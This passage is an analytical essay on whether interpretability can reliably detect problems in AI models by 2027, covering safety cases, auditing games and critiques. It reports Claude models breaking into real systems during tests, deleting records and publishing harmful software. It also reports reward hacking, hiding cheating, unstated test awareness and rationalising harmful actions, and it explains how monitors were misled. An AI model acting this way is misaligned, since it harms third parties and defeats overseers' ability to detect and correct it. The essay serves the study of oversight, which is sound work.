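| Date? | "By 2027" | Between April 2030 and April 2035 | 2026 or 2027 at the earliest |
| Judge or measure? | None | None | None |
| Confidence? | None | "Bet strongly" | "Could" |
| Anything follows from a miss? | No | No | No |

The bet is a forecast, but a loose one. "Bet strongly" could describe a 75 percent chance or a 95 percent chance. On the generous reading of "within 5-10 years", nobody can say until the spring of 2035 that Amodei has lost. He also made the bet conditional on the field's "current trajectory", so he could fairly blame a miss on a loss of funding or researchers.

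The warning is even harder to disprove. If no such system exists at the end of 2027, it will still be true that one could have arrived by then. Anthropic still takes the possibility seriously. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it updates, Anthropic calls it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams.

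If the powerful systems arrive at the end of 2027 and the MRI in April 2030, people will use those systems for more than two years without a reliable way to examine them. If the systems had come at the start of 2026 and the MRI took until April 2035, the gap would be over nine years. Amodei hopes that export controls on chips will give democracies a lead of a year or two over China, part of which they could use to improve interpretability before going further. Even a two-year lead would be slightly shorter than the smaller of these gaps.

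If the warning is right, a tool that finds most problems is the best that developers could have when the powerful systems arrive. It would then matter a great deal whether Anthropic had actually met its 2027 goal.

### What the goal leaves undefined

Nearly every word of the goal needs a definition.

The goal uses the broad word "interpretability", although most of the essay is about mechanistic interpretability, which aims to uncover the computation a model actually performs. It is therefore unclear whether a linear probe would count. This could decide whether Anthropic meets the goal, because Google DeepMind's probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly, while sparse autoencoders did worse.

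**"Reliably"** could mean that the method finds a given problem every time, that it rarely raises a false alarm, or both. The imaginary lie detector described earlier caught 90 percent of lies, but fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms were correct.

Counting problems to decide whether a method detects "most" of them gives every problem equal weight. A method that found nine kinds of clumsy flattery but missed a model's plan to sabotage its developers would have found 90 percent of the problems.

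Amodei comes closest to listing the problems when he describes a "brain scan", which he calls a long-run aspiration. It would have a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, flaws that allow jailbreaks, and a model's general "cognitive strengths and weaknesses". He also writes that there are a huge number of possible jailbreaks and that people discover them only by trying, so nobody knows how many a method must detect to reach the "most" that the goal requires. In 2025 Amodei knew of no evidence that a general tendency to deceive for the sake of power had emerged without somewhat artificial training, which leaves no known natural cases of power-seeking to test a detector on.

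Around the time of the essay, Anthropic wrote that its method for tracing circuits captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts. People needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of tens of words. At three hours per 50 words, a 5,000-word chain of reasoning would take 300 hours, or nearly two months of full-time work, even if the effort grew only in proportion to length. If AI advances as quickly as Amodei warned it could, the tools will have to work in 2027 on systems far more capable than any that existed when he set the goal.

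Strictly, "by 2027" means before 1 January 2027, but many people would use it to mean some time during 2027.

Amodei also didn't say who would judge whether the goal had been met. He thought governments shouldn't yet require companies to run an "AI MRI", because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". That is a sensible reason not to legislate, but the same uncertainty makes the goal hard for outsiders to check. He did suggest that governments require companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, which would at least give outsiders some evidence.

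Anthropic's later statements don't fill these gaps. Its interpretability research page gives the team's goal as explaining models' behaviour and using this to "identify problems that are hard to see from the outside", with no date or detection rate. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets exact dates for some goals, such as 1 July 2027 for a set of security improvements, and Anthropic commits there to reporting whether it meets them. The detection goal isn't one of these dated goals, and in October 2026 Anthropic retired the only alignment goal among them.

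### Nine planted flaws out of ten

One way to test whether Anthropic has met the goal is to plant flaws in models and see how many a team can find. In a hypothetical test, an outside auditor could train ten models, each with a different hidden flaw, and Anthropic's team might find nine of them using only interpretability.

Catching nine out of ten such flaws is consistent with any true detection rate from roughly 55 to 99.7 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval, so it does not establish that the method is 90 percent reliable. A method that caught only 55 percent of such flaws would still find nine or more out of ten between 2 and 3 percent of the time, and one that caught 99.7 percent would miss at least one of the ten about as often.

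The team has narrowly passed if "most" means more than half, but the result is inconclusive if it means nine in ten. If the team found 90 of 100 flaws, the interval would shrink to about 82 to 95 percent, but somebody would have to make 100 flawed models. The auditing game that Anthropic ran shortly before the essay, which Amodei cites as a sign of progress, used only one such model.

The auditor should also include some sound models, because correctly finding nine flaws would mean little if the team also reported flaws in most of the sound ones.

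Planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. Auditors can only plant flaws that somebody has thought of. A flaw that researchers add with a few days of extra training may leave clearer traces than one that developed over a whole training run. But a planted flaw might also be harder to find than most accidental ones, because an auditor can tie it to one odd phrase.

### Estimating what two audits missed

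With natural problems, nobody knows how many there are to find. Ecologists have the same difficulty with fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a later catch. Two audits of the same model can do something similar. With invented numbers again:

1. One audit finds 20 problems.
2. Another audit, by people who haven't seen that list, finds 15, and 10 of these are also on the list of 20.
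3. The later audit found 10 of the 20 problems already known, so it seems to catch about half.
4. If its 15 finds are about half of everything there is, the model has about 30 problems.
5. Between them, the audits found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 of the 30, or 83 percent.

That looks like "most", but the method assumes that the two audits find problems independently, which is rarely true. Some problems are easy to find, so both audits find them, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

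In the worst case, there are whole regions that neither audit examined. Suppose the model has 30 further problems that appear only after several days of continuous work, and both teams used short conversations. The audits would produce the same numbers, but they would have found only 25 of the 60 problems, or 42 percent. The claim to have found "most" of the problems would be false, and no one could tell from the results.

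Using different methods for the two audits helps because they would probably share fewer blind spots. If the audit that found 20 problems used only interpretability and the other used only behavioural tests, the result would also measure the share of problems that interpretability finds on its own, which is what the goal is about. That share would be 20 of about 30, or 67 percent.

### What a safety case would need

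Anthropic had already considered a much stricter use of interpretability. In 2024 it published three sketches of safety cases for a model at ASL-4, a level in its safety policy for models more dangerous than any it had then. *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, a forum post about them, identifies the writer as Roger Grosse. The sketches imagine a developer who can't rule out that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, and can't rule out that it is able to cheat on the developer's tests. One of them relies on interpretability, and works like this:

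1. The developer trains sparse autoencoders on every layer of the model. A weaker model, which isn't capable enough to be a deception risk, labels the features.
2. Researchers pick out features related to sabotage and sort them into moderate concern, such as deception, and high concern, such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan.
3. The developer watches these features whenever anyone uses the model. A feature of high concern ends the session. If such features become active more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.
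4. To find out whether the model behaves differently in tests, researchers turn up features linked to believing a statement. They then tell the model either that it is in a test or that nobody is watching, and compare what it does.
5. A red team makes misaligned models, and a blue team runs the whole procedure on them. The red team knows the procedure but not which features the blue team is watching, and must give a plausible account of how each flaw could arise in training.

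In the imagined results, the features of concern are active in every case of misbehaviour by three model organisms and in no harmless case. Switching the features off prevents the misbehaviour. The blue team catches every model that the red team makes.

The sketch thus requires catching every planted flaw, while the 2027 goal requires catching most flaws. How much stricter the sketch is depends on the number of attempts, which it doesn't specify. A blue team that catches three out of three could still have a true detection rate as low as 29 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is above 90 percent, the blue team would have to catch 29 in a row. Anthropic acknowledged that it wasn't clear where to set the threshold. For instance, the red team might win one round, and the blue team might then improve its methods and win every later round. Over repeated rounds, the blue team also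 learns to catch the kind of model that red teams happen to make.

Some of the other stated weaknesses are more basic. A feature for intending harm may be active when the model is writing about Voldemort, so a rule that ends the session whenever the feature is active would interrupt harmless fiction writing. There may be no set of features that is both rare in harmless use and present in every harmful plan.

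Missing features are probably the hardest part. The sketch proposes finding out how few training examples it takes to plant a hidden trigger, then training the autoencoders on enough data to learn a feature for anything that appears that often. Grosse concedes that this might be impractical, and Templeton and colleagues had already judged that finding a complete list of features would be too expensive with their methods.

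Anthropic said the sketches were neither a commitment nor a plan, and that none of them "fully succeeds". Still, they are the most detailed account it gave of how evidence from inside a model might justify releasing a dangerous one, and they show how far a tool that finds "most" problems would fall short of providing that justification.

In 2025 Anthropic tried writing a real safety case, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, a model already in use. Anthropic said it had never prepared a complete one of this kind and knew of no other leading developer that had. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the work took six months and information from hundreds of people, and the safety case filled about 60 pages. Bowman also reports that working with real deployments revealed constraints that the hypothetical exercises had missed.

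### Hubinger's eight levels

Evan Hubinger's 2022 post *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* gives another way to place the goal, by ranking eight abilities that interpretability tools might have, roughly from easiest to hardest. He calls the ability to understand a chosen part of a model "best-case" and the ability to tell whether some property exists anywhere in it "worst-case". He uses "deceptive" for a model that looks aligned because it understands its training and is playing along, not just for one that can lie.

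| Level | What the tools can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Explain most of the important parts of a trained model |
| 2 | Explain how those parts developed during training |
| 3 | Stay accurate about the parts even if developers train against the tools |
| 4 | Tell whether a property exists anywhere in a model that isn't deceptive |
| 5 | Tell how such a property developed in a model that isn't deceptive |
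| 6 | Do this for a model that isn't deceptive, even if developers train against the tools |
| 7 | Do it for a deceptive model that is trying to evade the tools |
| 8 | Do it for a deceptive model, even if developers train against the tools |

Anthropic's goal falls below level 4 if "problems" means ordinary faults. The company would have to search whole models, not just explain chosen parts, but could meet the goal without finding everything in them. If "problems" includes a model that pretends to be aligned during training, the tools would need to achieve at least part of level 7, which Hubinger thinks is extremely difficult.

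Hubinger suggests that a deceptive model could resolve to behave well until something very strange happened, and otherwise not think about the matter. It wouldn't need to know how its own activations work. He guesses that people could learn to beat any lie detector built with the neuroscience of the time, perhaps just by reasoning about how it worked.

Tools at level 4 are reliable only on models that aren't deceptive, and a developer can't use them to determine whether a given model is deceptive. So Anthropic could find most of the ordinary faults in a model, and have an excellent record of finding planted ones, yet learn little about whether the model was hiding something from the tools.

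Hubinger proposes getting around this by looking for something that deception requires and that is easier to detect. For example, a model that can't plan far ahead probably isn't carrying out a long-term plan to deceive its developers. The check doesn't work if a model can deceive without that ability, and he notes that a model with a short planning horizon might still cooperate with later versions of itself. A developer that sells agents to work alone for days would also find it hard to forbid long-term planning.

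Hubinger and Amodei differ over training against the tools. Hubinger wants tools that stay accurate when models are trained against them, because developers could then use them to remove faults as well as find them. Amodei sees interpretability as an independent check and would mostly avoid such training. In a footnote, he also advises against consulting the tools too often during a single training run, because each round of checking and changing the model leaks a little information about the test into it. This matters for the goal because a laboratory that kept adjusting a model until the scan came back clean would have little reason to trust the result.

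### Nanda's objection and his correction

The reply that drew the most attention was Neel Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, posted in May 2025. Nanda first framed it as a rebuttal of the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. He later added a note that, on closer reading, this was a stronger claim than Amodei had explicitly made. He changed the framing and apologised, but stood by the contents. The correction was fair, because Amodei had written in a footnote that he didn't mean to imply that interpretability was Anthropic's only tool for reducing risk. One commenter also pointed out that Anthropic had recommended a mixture of methods since 2023.

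Apart from that claim, Nanda and Amodei disagree less than the titles suggest. Nanda doubts that interpretability can give near-certain protection against superintelligence, while Anthropic's 2027 goal is to detect only "most" problems, in models that may be much weaker. Someone could consistently expect Anthropic to meet its goal and agree with Nanda. Nanda's doubts do conflict with the bet, in which Amodei expects a reliable diagnosis of "even very advanced AI".

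Nanda worries about errors in current tools and the lack of known answers to check their results against. He also worries that models contain a "long tail" of untidy rules and special cases alongside the clean structure that researchers can describe. He guesses that deception belongs to the clean part, but he can't be sure. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that researchers can't interpret them with these tools.

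He made one large exception, saying he wouldn't know how to predict the result if thousands of AI systems were doing interpretability research. In Amodei's argument, the "country of geniuses" makes interpretability urgent, but it might also supply the researchers to finish the work. Developers would first have to trust those AI researchers, which was the weak point of OpenAI's 2023 plan.

Nanda recommends combining imperfect defences that make different mistakes, with probes that take little compute as a first layer. He considers interpretability useful even when it is no more accurate than other methods, as long as it catches different things. The two audits above illustrate why. If they shared blind spots, they would miss the same problems, however accurate each was elsewhere.

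Several commenters defended Amodei's position. One argued that developers don't need to prove that deception is absent, only to find out whether it is rising or falling from one generation of models to the next. The commenter reasoned that a nearly aligned model would help make its successor more aligned, while a deceptive one would pass on its own aims, so developers could tell from the trend which was happening. The commenter acknowledged that this argument relied on further assumptions. A trend is easier to measure than an absence, but measuring it requires a test whose results are comparable across models, and measured deception would also fall if models got better at hiding it.

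Another commenter suspected that behavioural methods look better in research than they would in practice, because companies work much harder to make commercial models sound friendly than researchers do with their model organisms. Asking a model organism about its secret aims may therefore work when asking a commercial model would not, and the internals could be a more reliable source than the answers. Nanda agreed in principle and said he had tried to list behavioural methods that could still work under that kind of pressure.

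In the same exchange, a reader mentioned a probe for strategic deception that seemed to be 95 to 99 percent accurate. Nanda replied that he "would be shocked" if probes gave more than 99 percent confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new generations of models, though he said they might on a well-studied model and subject. His forecast has no date, but unlike the 2027 goal, it gives a number and specifies the test conditions.

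Commenters also disagreed with Amodei about what a detection would achieve. In another footnote, Amodei wrote that he was quite sceptical that even companies in democratic countries could slow down to deal with a risk without truly compelling evidence of danger. He thought interpretability was the most likely source of such "smoking gun" evidence. One commenter on Nanda's post doubted that evidence from inside a model could convince other people at all. The doubt seems justified if the evidence is a feature labelled "deception", because such labels can be very misleading. It is weaker if researchers change something inside the model and it then behaves alarmingly, because everyone can look at the behaviour.

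Nanda later became more pessimistic about the highest hopes for the field. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, Wiblin wrote that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was "probably dead".

### Hendrycks and Hiscott's case against mechanisms

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (15 May 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott went further than Nanda and argued that the field should get fewer resources. They cited DeepMind's decision earlier that year to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They described the decision correctly in the version on the AI Frontiers site, but overstated it in the newsletter version, where they wrote that DeepMind was giving mechanistic interpretability as a whole a lower priority.

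Their main argument is that large models are complex systems, like the weather. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracking each molecule, and psychologists don't explain a person by adding up neurons. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill less than a kilobyte, about a paragraph. They argue that if such a short description captured what the model does, the model wouldn't have needed to be so large.

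This is a strong argument against the goal of understanding everything in a model, but a weaker one against the goal of detecting problems. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is misleading its users doesn't need a short explanation of the whole model, just as a doctor can find a tumour without understanding everything in the patient's body. Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about exceptions is more damaging to Anthropic's goal. A short explanation keeps the general pattern and drops the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. A tool could therefore find most problems but miss the few that carry most of the risk.

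They also point to earlier interpretability results that did not hold up. Saliency maps, an early method, highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter to a network's decision. In 2020 researchers found that some of these maps barely changed when they replaced layers of the network with random numbers, so those maps couldn't be showing what the network had learned. In 2021 others found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of text. DeepMind spent months tracing one ability in its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the parts of the model it identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

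Hendrycks and Hiscott go too far in concluding that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". In Anthropic's auditing game, some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools, as Amodei had mentioned in the essay Hendrycks and Hiscott were answering. But the record justifies suspicion of any new method that has worked only on examples its inventors chose.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without first working out the mechanism. Hendrycks helped to develop it, so he isn't a neutral judge of its rivals. But it does read a model's internals, and would count as interpretability in the ordinary sense. They make a similar point about Amodei's comparison to an MRI scan, which shows blood flow in regions of the brain but can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron. If Anthropic met its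 2027 goal with such methods, it could claim success under the goal's wording, and Hendrycks and Hiscott could say that it had taken their advice.

One reader of the article questioned whether the two approaches are so separate. He had fine-tuned a small language model on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius and analyzed it with a sparse autoencoder. Of the 15 features he linked to this training, 13 had almost no effect when he removed them, much as the article would predict. But when he grouped features that tended to be active together, three of the five groups had between two and seven times the effect of the best single feature. This is one reader's account of one small model, but results like this would make the choice between mechanisms and broader patterns less stark than the article presents it.

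## 2025 to 2026: what interpretability found in models before release

Anthropic started testing its interpretability tools on a deliberately flawed model a month before Amodei announced the 2027 goal. Over the next year and a half, it also examined the internals of several new Claude models before releasing them. In July 2026, it discovered that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, which gave its methods an unplanned test.

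### Four teams look for a hidden objective

In March 2025, Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* described a flaw built around reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to give high-scoring answers. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot that has information about these mistakes can aim for a high score instead of helping the user.

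Anthropic planted the aim of doing whatever reward models like in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models. It first trained the model on texts about errors that reward models supposedly make, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model picked up dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. It also exploited errors it had only read about, so it had apparently learned the aim and not just a list of tricks. An auditor who noticed the chocolate would still have had to find the aim that caused it.

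Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it.

The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so the difference can't be credited to interpretability alone. The winning teams combined sparse autoencoders with searches of the data and attempts to provoke the model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) later reported that the interpretability tools had worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour to the training data behind it. This may be impossible for a flaw that arises naturally, because the data responsible could be extremely rare, or no particular data may be responsible.

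The experiment doesn't establish a detection rate either. Three teams succeeded, but there was only one flaw to find, and the model showed it in dozens of ways. A flaw that appeared only with users named Alice, for example, would have been harder to find.

### A satisfying account of one prompt in four

In March 2025, Anthropic published papers on circuit tracing, a method that replaces a model's neurons with learned features that do roughly the same job, then graphs which features influenced which on the way to a particular answer. The researchers wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried.

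One of the successes involved a model with the same kind of hidden objective. The model avoided revealing its objective when researchers asked, but the graphs showed mechanisms for pursuing it, built into how the model represented its role as an assistant. People hope interpretability can find what a model's answers conceal, as it did here, but these researchers knew the objective before they looked.

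A success rate of one quarter is a good start for a science but poor for an audit. If a model gives 20 suspicious answers, an auditor can expect satisfying explanations for about five. If one of the 20 is deliberately deceptive, it has a one in four chance of being among those five, assuming deception is no harder to trace than anything else. The researchers also decided for themselves which explanations were satisfying, and a satisfying explanation can be wrong.

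### What internals added before release

In its alignment assessments, Anthropic has used interpretability mainly to check whether a model recognises tests without saying so. Claude Sonnet 4.5, described earlier, was released in September 2025. It behaved almost perfectly in tests but worse once researchers suppressed its internal recognition of them, an effect that reading its answers alone could not have revealed.

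In 2026 Anthropic began using natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into sentences. These sentences suggested that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, both suspected a test more often than they said so.

The same tool also helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the tool's explanations of the model's activations indicated that the model was also considering how to avoid detection.

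The cheating case is more important for alignment. A model that takes a shortcut may only be badly trained, but one that also plans to hide the shortcut is much more dangerous, and the difference may not show in its behavior. In both cases, though, the researchers seem to have started from a fault they had already seen, so they used the tool to explain the fault rather than to find it. In the research on test awareness, they knew what to look for.

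According to Anthropic, tests in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, gave further evidence that models don't always write down everything they are thinking. This limits what Anthropic's reviewers can learn from the chain of thought, which was still their main source when they had to explain Mythos 5's behaviour later that summer.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

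A sparse autoencoder squeezes an activation into a few features from a long list, and a person then has to work out what the features mean. A natural language autoencoder squeezes it into a paragraph of ordinary text. Training one takes five steps:

1. Researchers make three copies of the model they want to study. They freeze one copy, run a large amount of text through it and record its activations.
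2. Another copy, the *activation verbalizer*, receives a single activation and writes an explanation of it in words.
3. The remaining copy, the *activation reconstructor*, sees only the explanation and tries to produce the original activation from it.
4. The researchers score the result by how closely the reconstructed activation resembles the original.
5. They use the scores to train the verbalizer and the reconstructor together, and repeat the process many times.

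In the toy network from earlier, the activations for text about cats were (0.8, 0, 0.35). Suppose the verbalizer writes "a text about cats" and the reconstructor turns this into (0.7, 0.1, 0.3). The cosine similarity to the original activations is about 0.99, so the explanation scores well. If the verbalizer writes "a recipe for bread" and the reconstructor produces (0.1, 0.9, 0), the similarity is only about 0.10, and training makes such explanations less likely.

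This method doesn't need known correct explanations to check against, because anyone can measure whether an explanation contains enough information to rebuild the activation.

The score doesn't reward truth directly, however. If an explanation includes a false detail that the reconstructor ignores, the score stays the same. A false detail might even raise the score if it has the right associations. This may be why the explanations sometimes contain inventions. One described the text as including the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't there.

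Anyone can catch that kind of error by reading the text. Anthropic points out that the same fault could affect claims about the model's reasoning, which are much harder to check. Those are the claims an auditor cares about. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across explanations and try to confirm them by other methods before fully trusting them.

Results from another method sometimes support the explanations. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet, the explanations showed it planning to end on "rabbit" before it wrote the line. Circuit tracing had found the same sort of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku a year earlier.

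Natural language autoencoders also take a lot of compute to run, because the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. At 300 tokens per activation, explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 3 million tokens of output for a single layer of the model. Anthropic considers it impractical to run them on every token of a long transcript or to use them to monitor a model throughout its training.

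The method also gives up on enumeration, because it describes only the activation in front of it.

### Unstated suspicions and a second auditing game

Anthropic tried the method on a test of whether Claude resorts to blackmail when it learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and has compromising information about them. In some runs Claude chose not to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but the explanations of its activations included phrases like "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

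In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while writing code, the explanations showed signs of test awareness 16 percent of the time, although Claude never stated any such awareness. They showed these signs on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. The figure was below 1 percent in real conversations on Claude's website, from users who had agreed to share their data for training.

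The last figure is the most useful of the three because it shows that the method doesn't report suspicion everywhere. But website chats differ from programming tasks in many ways, and real programming work would have been a fairer comparison. The true rates are also unknown, so the 16 and 26 percent can't be checked against them. If the verbalizer tends to describe neat, self-contained problems as tests, it will report more awareness on benchmarks whether or not the model has any.

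Anthropic also went back to the model with the hidden objective, this time without giving the auditor access to the training data that had planted the objective. The auditor found the objective 12 to 15 percent of the time with natural language autoencoders, and less than 3 percent of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

That is at least four times better, and it is stronger evidence for interpretability than the 2025 result because the auditor couldn't win by searching the data. But the auditor still failed at least 85 percent of the time, on a model with dozens of visible symptoms. If each attempt had an independent 12 percent chance of success, ten attempts would find the objective at least once 72 percent of the time. The attempts probably aren't independent, though, because whatever misled the auditor once is likely to mislead it again. The auditor would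 also have ten theories and no way to tell which was right. Anthropic called the game a toy model of misalignment and interpreted the results cautiously.

For the 2027 goal, this is a long way from "reliably" and from "most", though the goal doesn't rule out combining several tools.

### Break-ins that no audit predicted

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether anything similar had happened in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three cases within a day.

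In each case Claude was doing a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which a model has to get into a practice machine and find hidden information. The instructions wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other about how the machines were set up.

Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with nearly the same name, copied its users' data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. An unreleased research model got into an unrelated company's system and stopped when it recognised the company was real. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations before its announcement on 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

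The search had missed a fourth case, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it access.

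Anthropic found its four cases by searching text, for example for public web addresses. It did not use interpretability methods to find them, and it does not credit those methods with any warning. It wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders as part of its audit of Opus 4.6 before releasing the model in February, within weeks of the January break-in by an earlier version.

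This doesn't mean the tool misread anything, because it explains the activations researchers feed into it, and there is no sign that anyone fed it activations from that run. Anthropic had also never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. Like behavioural testing, a method that reads activations depends on somebody putting the model into the situation where the relevant activations occur.

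The situation was also rare. The first three cases involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. An auditor who picked 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six, even if the auditor understood every run perfectly.

Anthropic had one other chance to notice that something was wrong with Mythos 5. It had trained two versions of the model, one of which was trained in environments designed to teach it limits, for instance by giving it an impossible task and rewarding it only for accepting failure. The version trained without them did slightly worse on the alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic's staff found this version much more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now calls removing those environments a mistake made on imperfect information.

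### What the internals showed afterwards

In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning, and the company accepted that Claude believed this. In September, Anthropic withdrew its description, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

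Interpretability is meant to answer this kind of question, and Anthropic had the complete transcript, the model and its newest tools. The researchers read activations with two tools, the natural language autoencoder and the template lens. The template lens compares an activation with the average activation that comes just before a given word, such as "perhaps", in a large collection of text. It works much like the averaged "cat" direction described earlier. The researchers also ran behavioural experiments in which they restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, sometimes after editing what it had seen.

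| Method | Evidence used | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Show it each piece of evidence separately | Behaviour | It judged 79% of them to come from real systems, but called the evidence real in about 1% of its actions during the run |
| Add clues that the target was real | Behaviour | It said that the target might be real 88% of the time, up from about 11% |
| Ask about harm in a "private" note | Behaviour | It admitted possible harm 27% of the time, up from 13% |
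| Template lens, for words of doubt | Internals | Raised at 11.6% of positions where it called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in comparison text |
| Natural language autoencoder | Internals | A "this is real" signal in 44 of 234 actions (19%) that called the environment simulated |

The behavioural results are larger and easier to interpret. Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the target was real, but during the run it explained that evidence away. Such clues changed what it said, but at the point of committing to publish the software, it went ahead about 45 percent of the time with or without them. It dropped its original route altogether only when the researchers inserted an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of runs. Anthropic called the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness.

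The internal evidence points in the same direction but is much weaker. The 19 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how often the autoencoder produces "this is real" signals when a model is in a simulation and says so. The signal is more interesting because the text around these 44 actions contained no doubts that the verbalizer could have repeated. But the tool is known to invent things, and a transcript full of genuine web addresses might lead it to write "real" regardless of how the model interpreted them.

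The researchers also looked for rationalisation. They asked Mythos 5 whether its actions could do harm, and examined the activations behind 2,430 answers in which it called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. Explanations of the same activations vary between attempts, so the researchers generated five for each answer and counted a signal only if it appeared across at least ten tokens in at least three of the five. They found signs of rationalisation in 103 answers (4 percent), with explanations such as "building a justification for continuing".

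Anthropic offers an innocent interpretation, that the phrase may simply describe the text, because in those answers the model is writing an argument that its situation is simulated, and it would probably carry on afterwards.

Anthropic's researchers asked the unreleased research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 showed a stable rationalisation signal. For comparison, the researchers examined answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, and found no reliable signal.

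That is evidence that the signal means something, but its strength depends on the size of the comparison group. If the group was only the 15 remaining answers, a signal that appears in one answer out of 21 would be absent from all 15 nearly half the time by chance.

Anthropic concluded that the results from Mythos 5's internals were inconclusive on their own, and only "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal beliefs. The researchers trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because they had the most experience interpreting them. They were less sure about the activations and the edited transcripts.

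This ranking is awkward because Anthropic had just explained that it went wrong in July by relying on what the model wrote. The written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's existing automated monitors, which flagged only about 1 percent of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

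The classifiers that block hacking in Anthropic's released models would have stopped the three break-ins that the company examined closely. They probably read activations, since Anthropic tested them and reported "probe classifier scores", which covered only the models' actions. Each classifier flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in every transcript. But they flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet, because the exercise itself was hacking. Testers switch these classifiers off because they can't distinguish a model doing its exercise from one attacking a stranger.

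### When a model takes reality for a test

In the break-ins, models that had been told they were in a simulation reached the real internet, and behaved worse because they treated it as part of the exercise. This reverses the usual problem of evaluation awareness, in which a model behaves better because it recognises a test. A model's judgement of whether a situation is real therefore matters after release as well as during testing.

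It also makes the fault hard to measure. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for its successor Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for its successor Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. From behavior alone, the researchers couldn't tell whether a model would do the same to real people or had acted that way because it recognized the simulation.

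In principle, a reliable reading of what the model believes is real would settle this. Anthropic said that it hadn't repeated its detailed follow-up analyses on the simulated runs, so those runs lack even the weak internal evidence available for the incidents. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 still sometimes reason in this biased way, though much less often than older models. Anthropic hadn't tracked biased reasoning closely until it investigated the break-ins.

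### The weight that Risk Reports give to interpretability

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports on how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. These show how much the company relies on evidence from model internals to reach its conclusions. The February 2026 report has a subsection of about a page called "Exploratory interpretability investigations", alongside subsections on the model's ability to sabotage, whether its written reasoning is faithful, and exercises with model organisms. In a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic uses the same kind of evidence to argue that the model couldn't have undermined its own alignment assessment.

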